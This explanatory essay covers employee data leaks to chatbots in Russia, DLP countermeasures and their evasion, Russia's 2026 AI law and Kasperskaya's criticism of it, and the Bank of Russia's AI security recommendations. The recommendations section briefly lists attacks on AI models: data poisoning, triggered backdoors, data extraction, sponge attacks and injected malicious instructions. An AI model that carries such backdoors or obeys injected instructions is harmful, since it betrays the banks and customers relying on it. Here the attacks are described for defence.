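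The 300 telephone numbers exceed the company's limit of 50, so the program can block the prompt. If it has the function, it can instead replace the names with "Client 1" to "Client 300" and delete the numbers. The chatbot can still look for patterns in the discounts, and the company keeps the list that links the labels to the names. Välisluureamet recommends such pseudonymisation. It works less well for a very large client whom anyone in the industry could recognise from the size of the contract.

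The same employee could get the table out in other ways:

- Pasting 30 rows at a time keeps every message under the limit. The software has to add up the numbers over a whole conversation or day to notice.
- A screenshot has no text to compare until the software recognises the characters in the image, which takes time and introduces errors.
- The employee can describe a client in new words, such as "our biggest buyer, a steel mill, pays 12% below list price". This contains no telephone number and matches no row of the client database.
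- A photo taken with a private phone and uploaded over the mobile network never touches a system the company controls.

Personal accounts are a smaller obstacle. eSecurity Planet's *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds* reported that the security firm LayerX found that 71.6% of access to generative AI happens through non-corporate accounts and that copying and pasting bypasses traditional DLP. Pasting bypasses systems that watch only files and e-mail, but a program that reads the text on a company computer can inspect it whichever account the employee uses.

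Paraphrased text is harder to detect. In a paper for the American security training organisation SANS, Davis (2026) notes that most corporate DLP detection still relies on patterns or keywords, whereas recognising sensitive data requires context. Davis tests whether language models could recognise such data better.

InfoWatch has examined the same idea. In slides titled *Обеспечение доверия к генеративному ИИ в DLP-системе*, Zainulla Zhumaev, a senior research developer at the company, says that methods based on single words work poorly and that key phrases matter more. In 2012 Kasperskaya described InfoWatch's method as a comparison of vocabulary, so the company's thinking has evidently changed. Zhumaev finds that large language models classify text well, but they need clusters of graphics processors and run orders of magnitude slower than dictionaries. Dictionaries run quickly on ordinary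 processors, but linguists have to compile them by hand. He concludes that running every message through a large model is expensive and not always accurate.

Smaller models may help prevent these leaks. Shaojie Tang of the University at Buffalo says that, with the right training, small models on personal devices can detect privacy risks better than much larger cloud systems (University at Buffalo's *Your AI chat may reveal more than you think* (2026)). Checking prompts on the device also means a company doesn't have to send them all to an outside model for inspection, which would itself disclose the data.

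### Bans and approved tools

Companies were restricting chatbots by May 2023, when Apple limited its employees' use of ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (2023). Complete bans are uncommon in Russia. CNews' *UDV Group* (2026) puts them at 8% of companies, while 36% have no control over the use of AI. In Cyberdom's poll, 22% of employees reported a narrower ban, on uploading any work materials to outside AI services.

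A ban on chatbots is easy to explain and easy to enforce on company computers, but employees can still use chatbots on their own phones. The DLP system will record fewer leaks after a ban whether employees have stopped using chatbots or switched to their phones, so the ban will look successful either way. Solar argues that a complete ban is not always realistic because staff already rely on these tools. Solar sells the alternative to a ban, but its argument is sound for ordinary office work. A defence contractor may reasonably decide that the harm from one leaked drawing would outweigh all the time chatbots could save its staff.

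One in five employees told Cyberdom that they did not know which data they were allowed to share, and 9% did not think the material was confidential. Clear rules and training could help with both problems. Only 5% said their company had written rules, and 17% had received oral instructions. A useful rule names types of data. For example, a published brochure may go into any chatbot, a client table only into an approved one, and a password into none. A company has to sort its data before it can write such rules, but Kasperskaya estimates that most companies do not know what information they have.

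Another 16% of employees said they had passed on internal data because their company had no AI service of its own. Rules will not help them much if they still have to do the work. Among the managers and specialists, 30% wanted a corporate AI service for internal data, making it the most popular measure. If the company runs the model on its own servers, no outside provider receives the prompts, but the company has to pay for the hardware and the model may be weaker than the best public ones. The company must also enforce access rights within the service, or a trainee could use it to look up the directors' salaries.

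A paid business contract with an outside provider is cheaper to set up. It can rule out training on the company's data and limit how long the provider stores it, but the text still goes to an outside server. For most companies, approving a tool and banning employees from entering a short list of data seems better than banning chatbots altogether, though no published comparison of leaks before and after either measure settles the question.

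### Who sells the remedy

Like InfoWatch, many of the companies that publish alarming figures sell protection against leaks. Solar collected its data during trials of its own product. Kaspersky Lab announced its 97% figure alongside its new product, Kaspersky AI Firewall. In September 2026 Solar, the consultancy B1, the FinTech Association and the firm HiveTrace released a joint study under a headline describing AI data leaks as a factor in the growth of a new security market (CNews). These firms benefit when customers overestimate the danger, and they decide what to count and which number to put in the headline.

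The reply is that a DLP supplier sees every day what employees type into chatbots, which outsiders cannot. Researchers with no product to sell also use such data. A 2024 review of AI in cybersecurity from HSE University in Moscow opens with InfoWatch's count of 11,549 leaks worldwide in 2023. In a 2019 article, *Big Data Analysis in the Information Security of Enterprises*, Kasperskaya predicted that systems that analyse employees' behaviour would soon be in wide demand, because they could help companies prevent incidents instead of reacting to them. She was well placed to judge this, but she also ran a company that stood to gain from that demand.

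These firms' experience gives good reason to believe what they say about how data leave and which departments send them, but less reason to believe their percentages, which depend on definitions that the firms, as sellers, choose.

Independent bodies support the warning itself. Välisluureamet, the intelligence service of a NATO country, sells nothing and has no reason to help Russian software firms, yet it recommends much the same measures as they do: an AI policy, access restrictions, logging, monitoring and staff training. Independent figures are harder to find. *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that 77% of employees paste sensitive company data into AI tools, but the figure comes from LayerX, which sells browser security.

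A company can test the claims on its own traffic by running a DLP system in logging mode for a month and having someone with no stake in the sale read a random sample of the alarms. If the system flags 38% of interactions and half of the sampled alarms are harmless, it has found confidential data in 19% of interactions.

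## What Kasperskaya asks of the state

Kasperskaya is unhappy with Russia's first attempt to set AI rules for everybody. On 8 July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on supporting the development of AI. She said the same day that it was unclear why anybody needed the law in its current form. According to BFM.ru, she recalled that the bill was originally going to cover the risks of neural networks, but now only prescribed their use.

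### From regulation to support

The digital ministry's first draft was a bill on the "foundations of state regulation" of AI. It covered AI from development to use and gave duties to developers, service owners and users, as Soloviova (2026) explained in April in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*. Large companies and business associations warned that it would raise their costs and restrict access to advanced technology, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* (2026). The online magazine T-invariant objected in *Punished for a Prompt* that the draft was really about controlling what users ask and what machines answer. Kasperskaya would therefore not necessarily have wanted a stricter law, because it would create a privacy risk of its own if somebody had to monitor prompts to enforce it.

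By late June the ministry had softened the bill, renamed it and narrowed it to large general-purpose models. Elena Butaeva (2026), a legal scholar writing in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, counted eight fewer substantial articles than before. The text no longer mentioned users, although she thinks a law should define the rights and duties of owners, developers and users. CNews reported on 22 June that the authorities had also dropped the idea of banning foreign neural networks.

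Kasperskaya also objected to the procedure. On 2 July she said that the government had suddenly introduced the bill without public hearings while a Duma working group was drafting its own, according to Nakanune.ru's *Законопроект об ИИ ускоренно внесен в Госдуму в интересах бизнеса* (2026). After the vote she said that the law ignored expert opinion and that passing it within a week of its introduction was unprecedented for the IT industry (BFM.ru, 11 July). Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) dates the introduction to 25 June, which makes the interval 13 days. That is still very fast compared with the average of about half a year for bills in the previous Duma, a figure Valentin Malykh of the developer MWS AI gave Rossiyskaya Gazeta for *Закон для нейросети* (2026).

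Butaeva believes the deputies hurried because the professional community had asked them not to delay the technology. If so, the drafters did listen to some experts, mainly those who wanted fewer rules.

### Her objections to the text

Kasperskaya made her fullest criticism of the bill in a Telegram review, which bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes. She called the bill too declarative and inconsistent in its terms, and said it was "fundamentally ignoring security issues". She also said it gave the government too much authority, would cement a monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, and offered almost no protection for citizens' rights. She predicted that the Russian AI industry would collapse as a result.

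Her best-known complaint about the bill's terminology is that it would count Microsoft Excel as AI (Nakanune.ru, 25 June). The final law defines AI as technology that simulates human cognitive functions and achieves results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual activity, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). She has a point, since a spreadsheet adds up figures better than an accountant can. But this hardly matters in practice, because the law's main duties apply only to "large foundation models". *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists six conditions a program must meet to be one. Excel fails at least three of them, because the program must learn from data, serve as a basis for other software and have at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

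The same conditions create a more serious gap, which her Excel example does not show. A foundation model must perform many tasks, so the duties on large models do not apply to a program that only clones voices, the kind of tool most useful for a deepfake call.

The charge that the law ignores security is too strong. Safety is one of the law's stated aims, and developers of officially recognised Russian models will have to meet requirements on where they process and store data. But these rules mostly concern who controls a model and its servers, and do little to establish whether the model resists attack or gives true answers.

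Her fear of a monopoly concerns two categories of Russian model that can receive state support. A Russian company must build a "sovereign" model entirely by itself, whereas a "national" model may contain foreign components under an open licence. Tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, summarised by bne IntelliNews, found that Sberbank's GigaChat was the only one of five leading Russian models not built on Alibaba's Qwen, which makes it the obvious candidate for sovereign status. The national category could also admit models from T-Bank, MTS and Wildberries, so "monopoly" may be the wrong word. But all four companies are very large, and many of the software firms in Domestic Software, the association Kasperskaya chairs, would struggle to compete with them.

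The bill's drafters do not appear to have answered her objections point by point. When Sergey Boyarsky, head of the Duma's information policy committee, presented the bill, he described a race between China, the United States and Russia. That explains why the drafters favoured support over restrictions, but it does not address her objections about security. Some companies conceded that parts of the new version were disputable but still preferred it to the old one (BFM.ru, 5 July).

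### What the law does about the threats

Under the labelling rules, people who make AI content can choose whether to label it. Owners of large models must make it technically possible to embed an AI warning in generated sound, video and images. Websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people attach such a warning to what they post. Labels can help viewers recognise an honest advertiser's synthetic video, but a thief will leave the label off, and a phone call doesn't pass through a website. Compulsory labels would have the same weakness, and might help the thief if people came to assume that anything without a label was real.

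Under the law, those who develop, deploy or use large models will be liable for breaches, but sl.legal noted in August that the authorities had not yet set any penalties. The provision concerns breaches of the AI law itself, so it adds nothing obvious against fraudsters, who are already committing a crime whether or not they clone a voice.

The law could affect security most in state use of AI. The government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. According to the explanatory note, this mainly means state information systems, though Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list may be longer. The measure would reduce the risk that an official's prompt to a public chatbot ends up on a foreign server, but it would not stop officials from using foreign chatbots on private phones. Running a model on a Russian server also does not guarantee that the model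 is trustworthy. A national model can run in Moscow on Chinese components without sending any data to China, but it could still contain a fault that somebody hid in it during training.

Kasperskaya's remark that the law "only prescribes" the use of AI fairly describes the law's purpose, which includes speeding up adoption in key industries and public administration. The remark is less accurate about what the law requires, because it can dictate which models an organisation may use for certain work but does not generally require companies to use AI.

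Another law, on personal data, already provides some protection against leaks. Entering Russians' personal data into a foreign model may count as a cross-border transfer, which the company must report to the regulator Roskomnadzor. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise companies not to upload personal data to AI systems at all. But the law does not protect a secret drawing or a price list unless it contains information about people.

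The president signed the AI law on 26 July as No. 243-FZ, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September. In late September the law still placed no limits on developers, according to RBC's *Свобода или регулирование* (2026). In October the digital ministry said it was preparing six decrees to fill in the details. As of December 2026, the labelling rules, the duties of sovereign and national developers and the power to reserve uses for Russian models are due to start on 1 March 2027. If a system already uses another large model on that date, its owner may keep it until 1 September 2032, provided the data stay in Russia.

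Kasperskaya's complaint about excessive delegation is easy to understand, because the government will decide by decree who gets national status, how to check the models and where to require them. Sergei Karpovich of the IT group T1 defends this approach in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, arguing that a law should fix principles and responsibility and leave technical rules to decrees, which officials can update more easily. He is probably right about the technical rules, but the law itself could have specified which citizens' rights to protect, since that is not a technical detail.

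### The protections she finds missing

In her review of a bill, Kasperskaya lists four missing rights: to privacy, to be informed, to protection from automated decisions and to opt out of AI. She also complains that there are no safeguards for the trustworthiness and security of AI. She criticises the bill more than she sets out a programme, and readers have to infer how each right or safeguard would work.

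A right to be informed would presumably require a bank to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. Customers who know this may be less likely to trust a hallucination. Criminals would ignore the requirement, so it would offer little protection against deepfakes.

Protection from automated decisions would help people whom an AI system treats wrongly, such as an honest customer whose account it freezes. A bank employee would have to review the case. This only works if the employee has the time and authority to overrule the system, and it does not help a customer whose money is already gone.

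Opting out could keep a customer's face out of a bank's biometric database, but not off social media. A bill introduced in the Duma by 1 September offers a much narrower choice. Starting in September 2027, it would let users refuse recommendations of AI-generated content (Москва 24's *В ГД внесли проект о праве пользователей запретить рекомендовать им ИИ-контент* (2026)).

Privacy is the broadest of her four requests. A stronger right to privacy might deter companies from feeding customers' records into chatbots, but only if customers or a regulator find out.

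Trustworthiness checks could catch models that leak data or obey hidden instructions before a hospital or ministry installs them, but the checks are hard to keep current. If a check takes three months and the developer releases a new version every month, the approved version is always about three versions old. Karpovich says that approving every update would take a lot of resources and still not rule out errors. The cost would also be hardest for small developers to bear, so this wish conflicts with Kasperskaya's worry about Sberbank and Yandex. She has a commercial interest as well, since security requirements create work for security companies. Denis Astafyev, founder of the financial platform SharesPro, suggests limiting the burden by requiring strict checks and human control in medicine and other high-risk fields, but nothing comparable for a program that makes greeting cards.

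An expert draft law published in October comes close to several of her demands. It would create a register of trusted AI systems, give people the right to refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases, and require human review of important decisions. There is no evidence that Kasperskaya was involved in it. Neither the draft nor her list of rights would do much about AI-assisted hacking, because an attacker can run freely available tools on his own computer without registering them.

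### The Bank of Russia's recommendations

Three weeks before the Duma passed the law, the central bank published a far more detailed document on the security of AI in finance. The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) describes the document as the regulator's first to systematise these risks. It covers six groups of risks: bad training data, loss of confidentiality, malfunctions such as hallucinations, decisions nobody can explain, outside suppliers and open-source components, and disruption of the organisation's work.

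The Bank of Russia also lists eight methods of attack. In "poisoning", an attacker tampers with the training data, and could train a bank's fraud detector to treat certain suspicious transfers as normal. A model with a backdoor works properly until the attacker uses a prearranged trigger. In data extraction, the attacker queries a model until it outputs confidential information. In a "sponge" attack, the attacker sends inputs that take so much computing power that the service slows down. The other four are malicious instructions in a prompt or an outside file, distorted inputs that cause wrong answers, changes to the training algorithm, and "fuzzing", where the attacker tries many inputs to find a weakness.

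For payments, the advice is to have a person check what the AI has done and be able to change it, but only when both the AI is acting automatically in a critical process and the bank itself has rated the risk as high. The second condition gives banks a lot of freedom, though checking every payment would be impossible. Suppose a bank's AI handles a million payments a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 8,300 hours a day, or more than 1,000 people on eight-hour shifts. If the bank sends only the riskiest 0.1% to a person, one employee can nearly manage it, but the value of the check then depends on how well the bank picks those 1,000 payments.

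Kasperskaya's June column on banking named contractors, leaks and hallucinations among the dangers, and the recommendations address all three. Under the recommendations, banks should give suppliers only cleaned, anonymised or synthetic data for training, and write liability for security breaches into contracts. Suppliers should have to report vulnerabilities and incidents promptly. When deciding whether to trust a supplier's model, banks should consider, among other factors, certification, for which the AI law makes no clear provision.

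The two differ on phone fraud, the main subject of that column. The recommendations cover attacks on AI that a financial firm builds or uses, whereas a deepfake call uses AI to attack the firm's customer. The human check is of limited use here because the customer really does order the transfer.

The document is not binding: it "recommends" throughout and sets no penalties. A bank may hesitate to ignore its supervisor's advice, but a customer who loses money could not cite the recommendations as a legal duty that the bank had broken.

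### Who should own personal data

Kasperskaya has also reportedly held that Russians' personal data should belong to the state, including their search history, location, contacts, correspondence, photographs and videos. The attribution goes back to the news agency TASS but has no date, so it is weak evidence of what she thinks in 2026. It also leaves out her reasons, so any argument for the idea has to be reconstructed.

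The best argument for state ownership of data is probably that a state has more bargaining power than an individual. Someone who clicks "accept" cannot negotiate with a large internet company or find out where it sends the data. A state that owned the data could forbid their sale or export and punish companies that disobeyed. It would not need to hold copies itself, because an owner can set conditions for property that someone else holds. On this reading, state ownership would be a defence against foreign companies and governments. But a state can ban exports without owning the data, as Russia's existing rules on storing and transferring personal data show.

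If the state did collect the data, officials could leak it as easily as salesmen can. Kasperskaya built her company, InfoWatch, on preventing such leaks, and its state customers presumably buy its software for that reason. A central store would also attract thieves more than many separate ones would. The state may be able to afford better protection than a small online shop, but a single successful break-in would expose far more people.

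Surveillance is a harder objection to answer, because it applies even if no data leaks. Anyone who can read everyone's correspondence and track their movements can use that information against journalists or political opponents, and AI makes it practical to search more material than human readers could get through. Strict access rules and independent courts could limit the abuse, but the state would own the data and also police its own use of it.

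The idea is also hard to reconcile with her criticism of the AI law. In July 2026 she complained that citizens had almost no guarantee of privacy and no right to refuse AI. The state as well as companies would have to respect both rights. A citizen whose letters and photographs belonged to the state would have little basis for refusing to let an official run them through a neural network.
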